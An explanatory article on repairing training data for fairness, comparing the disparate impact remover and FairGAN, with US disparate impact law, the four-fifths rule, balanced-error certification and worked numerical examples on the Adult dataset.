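# The disparate impact remover and FairGAN: repairing group differences in training data

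## What repairing training data means and how it is measured

A classifier is a program that learns from past records to sort new cases into classes, such as applicants who will repay a loan and applicants who will not. If one group fared worse in the past records, the classifier will usually reproduce the difference. Repairing the training data means changing those records before training so that the classifier gives different groups similar results. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed a well-known method, the disparate impact remover, which shifts the values in existing records until the groups look alike. Xu and Zhang (2018), in *FairGAN*, instead trained a neural network to produce artificial records in which group membership is meant to be unrelated to everything else.

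Both methods address a problem visible in the Adult dataset, which contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. Among the complete records, about 11.4% of women and 31.2% of men earn more than $50,000 a year. If a company trains a classifier on this data to predict high income and makes offers to the people with favourable predictions, men will receive far more of the offers. Deleting the column that records sex does not prevent this.

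Deleting the sex column fails because the other columns carry much of the same information. One gives the person's relationship to the household, with values such as "husband" and "wife", and others give occupation and weekly working hours. Xu and Zhang trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, to predict sex from the remaining columns. Its error, averaged over the two sexes, was 15.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Feldman and colleagues removed sex, race and every column whose categories have no natural order, including relationship and occupation. A support vector machine trained on the remaining data still predicted high income for women at less than 80% of the rate for men.

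A feature that stands in for group membership in this way is called a proxy. Suppose a bank approves everyone who works at least 45 hours a week, and that 40% of men and 15% of women do. Women are then approved at three-eighths the rate of men, even though the bank never looks at anyone's sex. Deleting the hours column as well would lose useful information, because long hours presumably go with higher income within each sex. Data repair aims to keep what a feature reveals about people within each group while removing what it reveals about which group they belong to.

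S is the protected attribute, the group membership that should not drive outcomes. S = 0 for the disadvantaged group and S = 1 for the advantaged group. X is all the other features, and Y is the outcome, where Y = 1 is the favourable outcome.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In American discrimination law, disparate treatment means making a decision depend explicitly on a person's protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a procedure that appears neutral produces widely different outcomes for different groups, regardless of intent. Deleting the sex column rules out disparate treatment by the classifier but may barely reduce the disparate impact.

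The doctrine of disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A North Carolina power company required a high school diploma or a pass in two aptitude tests for its better jobs, in a state where 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. The US Supreme Court held that a requirement that excludes Black workers in this way is unlawful, even without discriminatory intent, unless the employer can show that it relates to job performance.

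Disparate impact is not illegal in itself, as Feldman and colleagues point out, because an employer can defend it as a business necessity. A fairness score computed from a table of outcomes can therefore show, at most, a disparity that needs to be justified.

Avoiding disparate impact can also conflict with avoiding disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their disparate impact by race, and the Supreme Court found that discarding them was disparate treatment of the majority group. Feldman and colleagues see a circularity here that any repair has to address. This includes their own remover, which needs to know each person's group to reduce the differences between groups, even though the classifier trained afterwards does not use S.

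### Ratio, difference and parity

The disparate impact ratio is the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the advantaged group's rate:

P(Y = 1 | S = 0) / P(Y = 1 | S = 1)

On Adult, this ratio is 0.1136 / 0.3125, or about 0.36. The diploma figures from Griggs give 12/34, or about 0.35. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a ratio above 1 means the nominally advantaged group is doing worse.

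The usual threshold for concern is 0.8, which comes from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Under its guidelines on employee selection (EEOC, 1978), a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate is generally considered evidence of adverse impact. For Adult to pass this four-fifths rule with the men's rate unchanged, 25% of women would have to be high earners, more than twice the actual share.

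The official 80% rule is more flexible than the version in computer science papers. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct has discouraged applicants from one group. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual. Feldman and colleagues apply only the 80% threshold and acknowledge that this ignores statistical significance. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but passing the threshold does not rule out adverse impact under the official rule. The National Law Review reported that the agency has moved to rescind the guidelines.

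Xu and Zhang use subtraction where Feldman and colleagues use division. Their risk difference is the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's rate:

P(Y = 1 | S = 1) − P(Y = 1 | S = 0)

On Adult, the difference is 0.3125 − 0.1136 = 0.1989, or about 0.20, the figure Xu and Zhang report for the real data. Statistical parity means that the two rates are equal, so the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1. Adult is far from parity on both measures.

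When the groups' rates are unequal, the two measures can disagree widely. If 80% of one group and 99% of the other receive a favourable outcome, the difference is 0.19, almost as large as on Adult, but the ratio is 0.81, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the rates are 1% and 2%, the difference is only 0.01, but the ratio is 0.5, which clearly fails the rule. The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. Comparing the shares of men and women on Adult who are *not* high earners gives a ratio of 0.6875 / 0.8864, or about 0.78, which is close to passing, whereas the size of the risk difference is 0.20 for either outcome. A result that looks good on one measure therefore deserves a check on the other, which requires the two underlying rates.

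Parity does not measure whether the predictions are right. An alternative standard, equalized odds, compares error rates. It requires the classifier to miss the same share of women as of men among people who really are high earners, and to wrongly select the same share of each among people who are not. A perfect classifier on Adult would meet this standard because it makes no errors, but its disparate impact ratio would still be 0.36.

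Achieving parity can also require predictions that contradict the records. A classifier that labels every man in Adult correctly and achieves parity must label about 31% of women as high earners when only 11% are, so its predictions are wrong by the records for roughly one woman in five. Whether this is a drawback depends on what one thinks of the records. Feldman and colleagues remark that lower accuracy may be desirable if the accuracy came from past discriminatory decisions. That seems right for records of past hiring decisions. It is less obviously right for Adult, where Y is a person's income rather than a decision about them, although one can reply that discrimination helped produce the incomes. Neither the remover nor FairGAN aims at equal error rates, so a classifier trained on their output could make quite different mistakes about women and men even if the method achieved its aim.

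### Changing the data instead of the classifier

*TABFAIRGDT* (Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues, 2025) still sorts the field by the three points at which a method can intervene. Pre-processing changes the data before training. In-processing changes the training itself, for instance by adding a penalty for unequal outcomes to the quantity that the classifier minimises. Post-processing adjusts the trained classifier's predictions. The remover and FairGAN are both pre-processing methods. According to *TABFAIRGDT*, such methods usually aim for statistical parity for a known protected attribute and a known outcome.

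The main advantage of repairing the data is that any classifier can then be trained on it. An in-processing penalty has to be built into a particular training procedure, so anyone who later wants a different kind of model has to start again. Feldman and colleagues trained three different classifiers on the same repaired data and argue that being free to choose a strong one helps preserve accuracy. Their test for disparate impact also requires only data, so a company can keep its decision algorithm secret. When real records are scarce, a generator can produce as many artificial ones as needed.

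Pre-processing rests on what Xu and Zhang call a fundamental assumption, that a classifier trained on data free of discrimination will make predictions free of discrimination. Whether this holds depends on what "free of discrimination" means. Randomly shuffling the sex column in the Adult dataset, for example, reduces the risk difference to about zero, because the column is no longer related to income. But X and Y are unchanged, so a classifier that learns to predict Y from X will still favour real men over real women as much as before. Xu and Zhang built two simple generators that amount to this kind of shuffling to show why it is not enough. Statistical parity in a dataset does not guarantee statistical parity in a classifier's predictions, which are what affect people.

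Independence between X and S guarantees parity in the predictions. If the features, taken together, have the same distribution among women as among men, then any rule that uses only those features must select the same proportion of each. Both methods aim to make X independent of S because this holds for every such rule. The guarantee only covers people whose features have the repaired distribution, so it may fail for new applicants whose data has not been repaired.

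The remover edits existing rows to achieve independence. Each row still belongs to a real person, whose sex and recorded income stay the same, but numbers such as weekly hours may rise or fall. Feldman and colleagues deliberately leave the label Y unchanged so that a classifier still has true outcomes to learn from. Because no label has changed, the repaired Adult data still has a disparate impact ratio of 0.36. Only the predictions of a classifier trained on it should move towards parity.

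FairGAN first draws a value of S, in the same proportions as in the real data, and then generates new features X and a new outcome Y to go with it, so no row describes a real person. The outcomes change along with the features, and the risk difference of the dataset itself should fall. By contrast, massaging and reweighting, two older pre-processing methods that Xu and Zhang describe, leave X unchanged.

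| Method | S | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massaging | kept | kept | changed for some people |
| Reweighting | kept | kept | kept, but records count unequally |
| Disparate impact remover | kept | edited | kept |
| FairGAN | drawn in the original proportions | generated | generated |

The choice also affects which columns one can use. The remover works on values that have an order, such as hours or exam scores, so Feldman and colleagues dropped unordered columns. FairGAN handles unordered categories too, so the two papers' results on "Adult" are based on different features.

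### The datasets behind the numbers

Feldman and colleagues tested the remover on three datasets, and Xu and Zhang used Adult alone.

| Dataset | Records | Protected attribute (S) | Favourable outcome (Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | sex, sometimes race | income above $50,000 a year |
| German credit | 1,000 | age, split at 25 | good credit rating |
| Ricci | 118 | race, white or non-white | combined exam score of at least 70% |

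Adult has 14 attributes per person and is by far the largest dataset, so its figures are the most stable, though there are doubts about it as a benchmark. German credit has 20 attributes per person. Feldman and colleagues divided its applicants into young and old at age 25 because earlier researchers had found that this split produced the most discrimination, and they wanted to examine a potential worst case.

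The Ricci data comes from the firefighters' exam in the court case. Each record lists the type of exam (lieutenant or captain), the oral, written and combined scores, and the test taker's race, with Black and Hispanic candidates merged into one group. A combined score of 70% made a candidate eligible, and actual promotions then depended on rank and the number of vacancies, but Feldman and colleagues simplify the outcome by counting everyone eligible as promoted. This makes Y an exact function of one column of X, so an unrepaired classifier can be perfectly accurate by applying the pass mark, and any repair that moves candidates across the mark will count as error. A third of the records are held back for testing, which is only about 39 people. If they were split evenly by race, one more pass or fail would shift a group's rate by about five percentage points. The EEOC guidelines advise against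 relying on the ratio alone when numbers are this small.

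## Testing whether the features reveal the group

If X and S are independent, every classifier built on X satisfies parity, so one can test a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. Feldman and colleagues describe the test with two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice makes decisions with a secret algorithm that uses only X, and Bob has to check it for disparate impact. He tries to predict each person's S from X. If he does hardly better than chance, X does not hold enough information for Alice's algorithm to favour one group heavily, even by accident. This applies to any outcome Alice might want to predict, including outcomes missing from the data. Bob must still trust Alice not to use S in secret.

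### The balanced error rate

Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of how well Bob does. If 90% of a company's applicants are men, guessing "man" every time is right nine times out of ten and uses no information about anyone. The balanced error rate (BER) avoids this by taking the error in each group separately and averaging the two:

BER = [P(guess 1 | S = 0) + P(guess 0 | S = 1)] / 2

If Bob guesses "man" every time, he is wrong about every woman and right about every man, so his BER is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. A perfect predictor has a BER of 0. If Bob's BER is above 0.5, he can bring it below 0.5 by reversing all his guesses, so a BER above 0.5 does not mean the group is better hidden than at 0.5.

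Feldman and colleagues call a dataset ε-fair if every possible predictor of S from X has a BER greater than ε. If at least one predictor has a BER of ε or less, S is ε-predictable. The linear support vector machine that predicted sex on Adult with a BER of 0.154 therefore shows that Adult is not 0.154-fair, and a predictor with a lower BER would show that Adult also fails at a smaller ε.

### From disparate impact to a threshold

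The test needs a value of ε high enough to rule out a disparate impact ratio of 0.8 or less. Feldman and colleagues find it by turning a classifier with disparate impact into a predictor of S. Suppose Alice's classifier selects a share b of the disadvantaged group and a share p of the advantaged group. Bob guesses that everyone it selects is advantaged and everyone it rejects is disadvantaged.

1. Bob is wrong about the disadvantaged people she selects, a share b, and about the advantaged people she rejects, a share 1 − p.
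2. His balanced error is (b + 1 − p)/2, which equals 1/2 − (p − b)/2.
3. If the ratio b/p is 0.8 or less, p is at least 1.25b, so the gap p − b is at least b/4.
4. His balanced error is then at most 1/2 − b/8.

Any classifier that violates the four-fifths rule can thus be used to predict S with a BER of at most 1/2 − b/8. If no predictor of S has a BER that low, no classifier can violate the rule, and Bob can certify the data.

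On Adult, b is 0.1136, the share of women who are high earners, so the threshold is 0.5 − 0.1136/8, or about 0.486. Guessing that every high earner is a man and everyone else is a woman gives a BER of (0.1136 + 0.6875)/2, or about 0.40. This is below the threshold, so a classifier that reproduced the recorded incomes would reveal sex well enough to fail the test. The support vector machine predicted sex from the features with a much lower error, 0.154. FairGAN's generated data also fail, with a BER of 0.386.

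The argument also works in reverse, because Alice could use a predictor of S as her classifier and select everyone it labels as advantaged. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, show that if the predictor's BER is ε, the resulting ratio is at most 2ε. With the support vector machine on Adult, the ratio would be 0.31 or lower. For a BER between 0.4 and 0.5, this bound doesn't prove a violation, and whether there is one depends on how many people the predictor labels as advantaged. A failed test shows that the features make disparate impact possible, but Alice's actual classifier might not have it.

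### The lowest possible error

The certificate depends on the best possible predictor of S, which has a simple description. For each combination of feature values, it guesses the group in which that combination is more common. Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, prove that its balanced error is

lowest BER = (1 − TV)/2

where TV is the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of X, the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event. A made-up example with one feature shows why.

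| Weekly hours | Women | Men | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 50% | 20% | woman |
| 35 to 44 | 35% | 40% | man |
| 45 or more | 15% | 40% | man |

Working under 35 hours is the event whose probability differs most between the groups. It is true of 50% of women and 20% of men, so TV is 0.30. The best guesses are wrong for the 50% of women who work 35 hours or more and the 20% of men who work less. These error rates average 0.35, which matches the formula.

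Selection by a classifier is also an event that depends only on X, so the gap p − b can never exceed TV. It follows that p is at most b + TV, which gives del Barrio and colleagues' bound on the disparate impact ratio:

ratio ≥ b / (b + TV)

In the example, a bank that approves everyone working at least 35 hours selects 50% of women and 80% of men. The ratio of these rates is 0.625, which equals the bound. Requiring 45 hours instead gives a ratio of 15/40, or 0.375, slightly above its bound of 0.33.

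Passing the four-fifths test is the same as having a TV below b/4, which is about 0.028 on Adult. Any fact computed from the features, however complicated, would then have to be true of men and women at rates less than three percentage points apart. In the made-up table, the shares working long hours already differ by 25 points.

### Low selection rates

The bound on the ratio weakens as b falls, so a certificate covers only classifiers that select at least a share b of the disadvantaged group. Suppose, in an example that does not come from the papers, that repaired data have a TV of 0.02. The best predictor's BER is then 0.49, and the data pass at b = 0.114, where the threshold is 0.486. Any classifier that selects at least 11.4% of women will have a ratio of 0.85 or more. But an employer with few places might select 1% of women and 3% of men. A TV of 0.02 allows this gap of two percentage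 points, and the ratio is 0.33.

The certificate in this example is valid for the selection rate used to compute it, but it is useless to the employer because at b = 0.01 the threshold rises to 0.49875 and the same data fail. Anyone using the test should therefore set b to the lowest selection rate they expect in use, which may be far below the rate in the training data. Feldman and colleagues give similar advice for a different reason, recommending the bottom of b's plausible range when b is uncertain.

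The paper also points out that a company under investigation could exploit this weakness by interviewing many people from the disadvantaged group without hiring them, which lowers b. Even severe disparate impact can then occur with a BER very close to 0.5, which Bob will struggle to distinguish from chance.

The risk difference avoids this problem because it is at most TV at every selection rate, so a TV of 0.02 guarantees a gap of no more than two points. For the ratio, Menon and Williamson provide an exact test that does not need b. It treats the classifier's decision as a guess at S and gives a weight of 5/9 to mistaking disadvantaged people for advantaged ones and 4/9 to the opposite mistake, rather than weighting them equally. The ratio is at least 0.8 exactly when this weighted error is at least 4/9, or about 0.444. The employer's classifier scores (5/9)(0.01) + (4/9)(0.97), or about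 0.437, so it fails the test.

If no predictor has a weighted error below 4/9, every classifier satisfies the four-fifths rule, however few people it selects. This requirement is very strict because no combination of feature values can be more than 1.25 times as common in the advantaged group as in the disadvantaged group. The value "husband" in the relationship column of the Adult dataset would violate it on its own. Most users will probably have to accept a certificate that is limited to a stated selection rate.

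### Running the test

In practice Bob has to train a predictor. Feldman and colleagues use a support vector machine with class weights. Minimising the balanced error directly is computationally intractable, so they replace it with a smoother penalty that grows as a person falls further on the wrong side of the boundary:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C [ (1/2n₁) Σ ξ over S = 1 + (1/2n₀) Σ ξ over S = 0 ]

Here w holds the coefficients that define the boundary, ξ is each person's penalty, and n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. C sets how much the penalties count relative to keeping the coefficients small. Dividing each group's penalties by its size gives both groups the same total influence. With 900 men and 100 women, a mistake about one woman counts as much as mistakes about nine men.

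In the experiments, ordered categories were converted to integers and every feature was rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The regularisation setting was chosen from 13 values between 0.001 and 1,000 by taking the one with the lowest balanced error in cross-validation. The data pass the test if the predictor's balanced error is above 1/2 − b/8.

Bob should measure the error on people held out of the training set, since a flexible model can memorise the group of everyone in it. The held-out set also has to be large, because the threshold can be close to chance. On Adult, it is only 1.4 percentage points below chance. With 5,000 women and 10,000 men held out, the standard error of a BER near 0.5 is about 0.4 points, which is small enough for the test to be useful. With the roughly 39 people held out in the Ricci data, the standard error would be about 8 points even if the races were evenly split.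 The threshold is never more than 12.5 points below chance, so a test on Ricci alone can certify very little.

A more basic difficulty is that Bob never knows whether he has found the best predictor. The data fail the test if his model predicts the group well, but he may get a poor prediction only because he chose the wrong model. Suppose that all the women in a dataset are either young part-timers or older full-timers, all the men are young full-timers or older part-timers, and the four types are equally common. Neither age nor hours alone predicts sex, and a logistic regression that adds up their separate effects does no better than chance. Yet the two features together identify everyone's sex, so a certificate based on the logistic regression would be worthless.

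The same thing can happen with a single feature. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, generated 10,000 artificial records in which a group making up 20% of people was concentrated in one range of a numerical feature. In the strongest version, 91% of the people in the most revealing tenth of the records belonged to the group. Yet an AUC adapted from Feldman and colleagues' test was only 0.52. AUC is the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a random member of the group than to a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. A predictor that guessed "member" only inside the revealing range would have a BER of about 0.28.

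Sharma, who works at the lending-technology company Upstart, proposes flagging a feature if any of its values or ranges is much more common inside the group than outside it (for example, 19 times as common). On Adult, the test flags "husband" as a proxy for male and "wife" as a proxy for female. It finds rare but revealing values that barely affect the BER, which averages over everyone. In another of Sharma's simulations, 1% of people had a certain value and 92% of those people belonged to the group, yet the best possible BER from that feature is still about 0.48. However, the test checks one feature at a time, so it would miss the combination of age and hours in the previous example and cannot replace a predictor that uses all the features together.

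The practical remedy is to train several different kinds of model and use the lowest held-out error. Feldman and colleagues point out that better learning algorithms are better at discriminating in subtle ways but also make the test more sensitive.

### The certification experiments

Feldman and colleagues tried the test on the Ricci, German credit and Adult data. For each dataset, they used the original and 20 copies repaired to different degrees. They trained three classifiers on every version: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and Gaussian naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. They computed the balanced error from the predictions of S and the disparate impact ratio from the predictions of Y, then plotted one against the other.

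A failure of the certificate would appear as a point with a BER above the threshold and a ratio below 0.8. There were only a few such points, all very close to the line, and Feldman and colleagues attributed them to error in the estimate of b. At many other points, S was predictable but the ratio was above 0.8. These do not contradict the theorem, because failing the test only means that some classifier could have disparate impact. Feldman and colleagues report that for every version that failed, at least one of the three classifiers had a ratio close to or below 0.8. The threshold was therefore not needlessly strict on these datasets.

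These results are encouraging, but the experiments did not test the guarantee rigorously. Bob had to guard against only the same three simple kinds of classifier that he used to predict S, and none was designed to discriminate. The researchers also weighted favourable and unfavourable outcomes equally in training, which on Adult tends to produce more favourable predictions than there are high earners. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about very selective classifiers, where the certificate is weakest.

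In the Adult results, the BER for predicting sex with naive Bayes reached 0.5 and stayed there while further repair continued to raise the disparate impact ratio. Naive Bayes was probably too weak a predictor to detect the information about sex still in the features. Feldman and colleagues instead explain that the BER cannot go above 0.5 even if the predictions of income continue to become fairer. But if 0.5 had been the lowest error any predictor could achieve, TV would have been 0 and the ratio already 1, apart from sampling error.

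### Recent audits and stronger guarantees

On Adult, newer models do not seem to predict the protected attribute much better than simple ones. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) compares logistic regression, boosted decision trees and neural networks with up to two hidden layers, all predicting the attribute from the internal representation of a model trained in the ordinary way. All reached an AUC of 0.93. A separate neural network had a balanced error of 0.14, close to the 0.154 that the linear model of Xu, Zhang and colleagues achieved when predicting sex from the features themselves. After training designed to remove the protected attribute from the representation, the AUCs fell to between 0.56 and 0.58, so some information remained, and the choice of predictor again made little difference.

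This test can give a less clear result on credit data. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) audited 30,000 records of Taiwanese credit card customers, using logistic regression and XGBoost, a form of boosted trees. The credit models had disparate impact ratios near 1 (at most 0.99). Yet models trained to predict gender from the other features reached an AUC of up to 0.65, mostly from age and marital status. Credit limits and recent bills also carried some information about gender.

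Navya and colleagues conclude that the credit models contain bias that the usual fairness measures miss. The certification theorem supports a weaker conclusion. An AUC of 0.65 guarantees a predictor with a BER of at most about 0.42. About three-quarters of the customers did not default, and if b is also about 0.75, the threshold is 0.406, so the reported AUC is consistent with either passing or failing the four-fifths test. Because so many people receive the favourable outcome, features can reveal a fair amount about gender without making a ratio below 0.8 possible. The same features could do much more harm if a lender used them to choose a few customers for a special offer.

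Trying more models cannot prove that the best one has been found. In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) note that several earlier studies found that methods that train one neural network to hide S from another often overstate how well they hide it, because a different predictor can still recover S. FARE avoids the search by making the best predictor easy to calculate. A decision tree sorts people into a limited number of cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same new features. As in the table of working hours, the best guess in each cell is whichever group is relatively more common there.

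Jovanović and colleagues then estimate the groups' shares in each cell from a finite sample and add a margin for sampling error. This gives an upper limit, which holds with a chosen high probability, on the risk difference of any classifier trained on the cells, including one designed to discriminate. On several real datasets the limits were low enough to be informative, and some were below the gaps that other methods had produced. The drawback is that the method erases differences between people in the same cell. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) offers a related method in which the user chooses the limit in advance.

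A limit on the risk difference still has to be converted into a limit on the ratio of selection rates. If 11.4% of women are selected, as in Adult's recorded outcomes, a certified limit of 0.03 on the difference allows a ratio of 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

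## Repairing one feature at a time with the disparate impact remover

When a dataset's features reveal S, the disparate impact remover changes those features one column at a time. It gives each person a new value that depends only on their rank within their own group. A woman who works longer hours than 80% of women and a man who works longer hours than 80% of men end up with the same number in the hours column. Users can choose full repair, which aligns the groups completely, or move the values only part of the way.

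### The algorithm

Feldman and colleagues repair a value in four steps:

1. Find the person's rank, which is the share of their own group with the same value or a lower one.
2. Look up the value at that rank in every group, including the person's own.
3. Take the median of these values. With two groups, this is the point halfway between them.
4. Replace the original value with the median.

As a formula, for a person in group s with the value x:

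repaired value = median over all groups g of Q_g(F_s(x))

F_s(x) is the person's rank in their own group, and Q_g is the quantile function of group g, which returns the value at a given rank. An online copy of the paper mistakenly has "max" instead of "median" in the definition. The formula is correct in the 2015 conference version by Feldman and colleagues and in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016), a follow-up by Adler, Falk and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the original paper.

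The paper illustrates the repair with invented scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test. Women's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's with a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50, so men are the disadvantaged group. A woman z standard deviations above the women's mean has 550 + 100z points, and a man in the same position among men has 400 + 50z. The repair moves both scores to their midpoint, 475 + 75z, so the repaired scores of both groups have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75.

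| Position in own group | Woman's score | Man's score | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 deviation below the mean (16th percentile) | 450 | 350 | 400 |
| At the mean (50th) | 550 | 400 | 475 |
| 1 deviation above (84th) | 650 | 450 | 550 |
| 2 deviations above (97.7th) | 750 | 500 | 625 |

Feldman and colleagues describe the last row as the 95th percentile, but its scores are two standard deviations above the mean, which is about the 97.7th percentile. At the true 95th percentile, a woman with 714 points and a man with 482 would both receive about 598.

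Suppose a college admits everyone with at least 550 points. On the original scores, half of the women and about 0.1% of the men qualify. On the repaired scores, 16% of each group qualify. If the groups are equally large, the college has to lower its cut-off to about 525 to admit as many people as before. It then admits women whose original scores were above 617 and men whose original scores were above 434.

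### Why the target is the median

Feldman and colleagues want to change the data as little as possible. They measure change by the earth mover distance. If one pictures a distribution as a pile of earth, this is the average distance the earth must travel to form another pile. For a single numerical feature, it equals the average gap between the values at the same rank in the two distributions:

d(A, B) = ∫₀¹ |Q_A(u) − Q_B(u)| du

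The target distribution should have the smallest possible total distance to all the groups. The distance is an average over ranks, so we can choose the best target value at each rank separately. This value is the median of the groups' values at that rank, because moving away from the median brings the target closer to at most half of them and further from the rest. The medians rise with rank, so they form a valid distribution.

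With two groups, however, other points meet this criterion as well as the halfway point does. In the SAT example, each group moves by about 75 points on average, for a total of 150. Raising only the men's scores, by about 150 points, would require the same total movement. The halfway point divides the change evenly and is the only choice that minimises the total *squared* distance. The misprinted maximum would also remove the difference between the groups, and with two groups it would require no more movement than the halfway point. With three groups, the median is the middle group's value, and using the maximum requires more movement.

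The total also gives each group equal weight, regardless of its size. Men outnumber women in Adult, so if every person's movement counted equally, the men's distribution would be the target that minimizes the total, and only women's records would change.

The exact target may matter less than this suggests. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, recommend using the distribution of all groups pooled together as the target, which preserves the column's overall distribution. But they point out that some models, such as random forests, depend only on the order of the values. These models give the same predictions for any target with enough distinct values.

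### Why the repaired feature is independent of the group

If a feature is continuous, no two people have the same value, so exactly 10% of women and 10% of men are in the bottom tenth of their own group. The same is true of every other fraction, so ranks have the same distribution in both groups. The remover converts ranks into new values by the same rule for everyone. In the SAT example, people up to the 63rd percentile of their group receive at most 500 points, so 63% of women and 63% of men have a repaired score of 500 or less. The percentages match at every other score too, so the two groups have identical distributions of repaired scores. The total variation distance is therefore 0, and nobody can predict S from the repaired feature with a balanced error rate below 0.5.

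The proof covers one feature at a time. Several repaired features may still reveal S when combined, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee this method removes all of a protected attribute's influence.

The repair also keeps people in the same order within their group. If one woman has a higher score than another, she also has a higher rank. The value at a higher rank is higher in every group, so the median of those values, which becomes her repaired score, is higher too. Feldman and colleagues hope this will let a classifier continue to choose stronger applicants over weaker ones.

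Repair can change the ranking of people from different groups. A woman with 600 points drops to 512.5, while a man with 475 rises to 587.5 and overtakes her.

### Unordered categories

The algorithm needs values it can rank, which is why Feldman and colleagues dropped the unordered columns.

Adler and colleagues extend the repair to unordered categories by taking the median of each category's share instead of the median of values. Suppose 50% of women have clerical jobs, 20% manual and 30% managerial, and the shares for men are 20%, 40% and 40%. The targets are then 35%, 30% and 35%. The algorithm changes the recorded job type of 15% of the people in each group, which is the fewest changes that reach these targets.

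Categories have no order, so the repair has no ranks to preserve and relabels an arbitrary set of clerical workers as managers. With three or more groups, the categories' median shares may not add up to 100%. Adler and colleagues designed this repair for auditing, in which they remove a feature's influence from the data and measure how much less accurate an existing model becomes. Arbitrary changes seem more acceptable for that purpose than for decisions about the people in the records.

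### Ties

The proof of independence fails if many people share a value, as they often do in the Adult dataset. MathWorks' documentation for *disparateImpactRemover*, a MATLAB version of the remover, shows a preview of the training data. Seven of the first eight people have no capital gain, and five work exactly 40 hours a week.

The extreme case is a yes-or-no feature. Within a group, everyone with a 0 has the same rank and must receive the same new value, and the same is true of everyone with a 1. Johndrow and Lum conclude that the repair leaves such a feature essentially unchanged.

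Taken literally, the formula can even make sex easier to predict from the repaired feature. Suppose 60% of women and 30% of men have a 0, and everyone else has a 1. Women with a 0 have a rank of 0.6. At that rank, the women's value is 0 and the men's is 1, so these women receive 0.5. Men with a 0 have a rank of 0.3, where both values are 0, so they keep their 0. Everyone with a 1 keeps it. After the repair, everyone with 0.5 is a woman and everyone with 0 is a man, so the lowest balanced error for predicting sex falls from 0.35 to 0.20.

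Johndrow and Lum solve this by breaking ties at random. A woman with a 0 receives a random rank between 0 and 0.6, and a man with a 0 receives one between 0 and 0.3. If the groups are equally large, 45% of all people have a 0. With the pooled distribution as the target, everyone with a rank up to 0.45 therefore receives a 0. This changes a quarter of the women's 0s to 1s and about a fifth of the men's 1s to 0s. The feature is now independent of sex, but two women with identical records can receive different values.

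### Small groups

A person's rank tells us little in a small group, so Feldman and colleagues let the size of the smallest group determine how finely the repair distinguishes between people. If a dataset has 100 women and 900 men, they divide each group into 100 buckets by rank, with one woman or nine men in each. They take the median value in each bucket, then replace the values in corresponding buckets with the median of those medians. Nine men with different values therefore receive the same repaired value, and one woman affects it as much as all nine men together.

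According to Johndrow and Lum, this rules out protected attributes with many values, including continuous ones such as exact age, unless one first divides the values into a few broad groups. They instead estimate the ranks with regression models, a method that can work with small groups but depends on the models being accurate.

The MathWorks documentation includes a test on the Adult dataset with five racial groups. The test fully repairs five numerical features and trains an ensemble of decision trees on the repaired data. The table gives each group's disparate impact ratio relative to white people on the test data.

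| Group, as named in the data | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Asian-Pac-Islander | 1.72 | 0.97 |
| Black | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Other | 0.67 | 0.86 |

Accuracy fell slightly, from 80.2% to 79.6%. But the ratio for Black people barely improved and still fails the four-fifths rule. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the reason, because they are the largest of these four groups. MathWorks does not offer an explanation. Ties in the capital gain and hours columns may be responsible, or relationships between the features. Another possible reason is that the ratios give some people more weight than others to reflect the US population, whereas the repair counts every record equally.

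### Equal rank and equal merit

Full repair treats people as equals if they have the same rank within their own groups. With its new cut-off, the college in the SAT example rejects a woman who scored 600 and admits a man who scored 440. Whether this is fair depends on what the scores measure.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on, such as an applicant's ability, from the available measurements, such as test scores. They call the first the construct space and the second the observed space. Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so a claim that a decision is fair depends on an assumption about it. The three researchers, who also worked on the remover, describe two such assumptions, which they call worldviews.

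"What you see is what you get" assumes that the measurements are essentially accurate, so the difference between any two people in the data is close to the real difference between them. If a combination of test scores and school grades measures ability to succeed at college, applicants with similar scores should be treated similarly. The woman with 600 points is a stronger applicant than the man with 440, and she loses a place under the repair only because other women also scored well. Friedler and colleagues conclude that methods that equalise groups are unfair under this worldview.

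The "we're all equal" worldview assumes that the groups have almost the same distribution of the relevant qualities, with an earth mover distance close to 0. A large gap in the data must then come from how the data were produced. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that the verbal questions on the SAT function differently for African American test takers, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability. If a similar flaw caused the men's 150-point deficit in the example, a college that used the raw scores would be discriminating against men. Under this worldview, equalising the groups prevents discrimination. Friedler and colleagues interpret feature repair as an attempt to reconstruct the true qualities behind the data.

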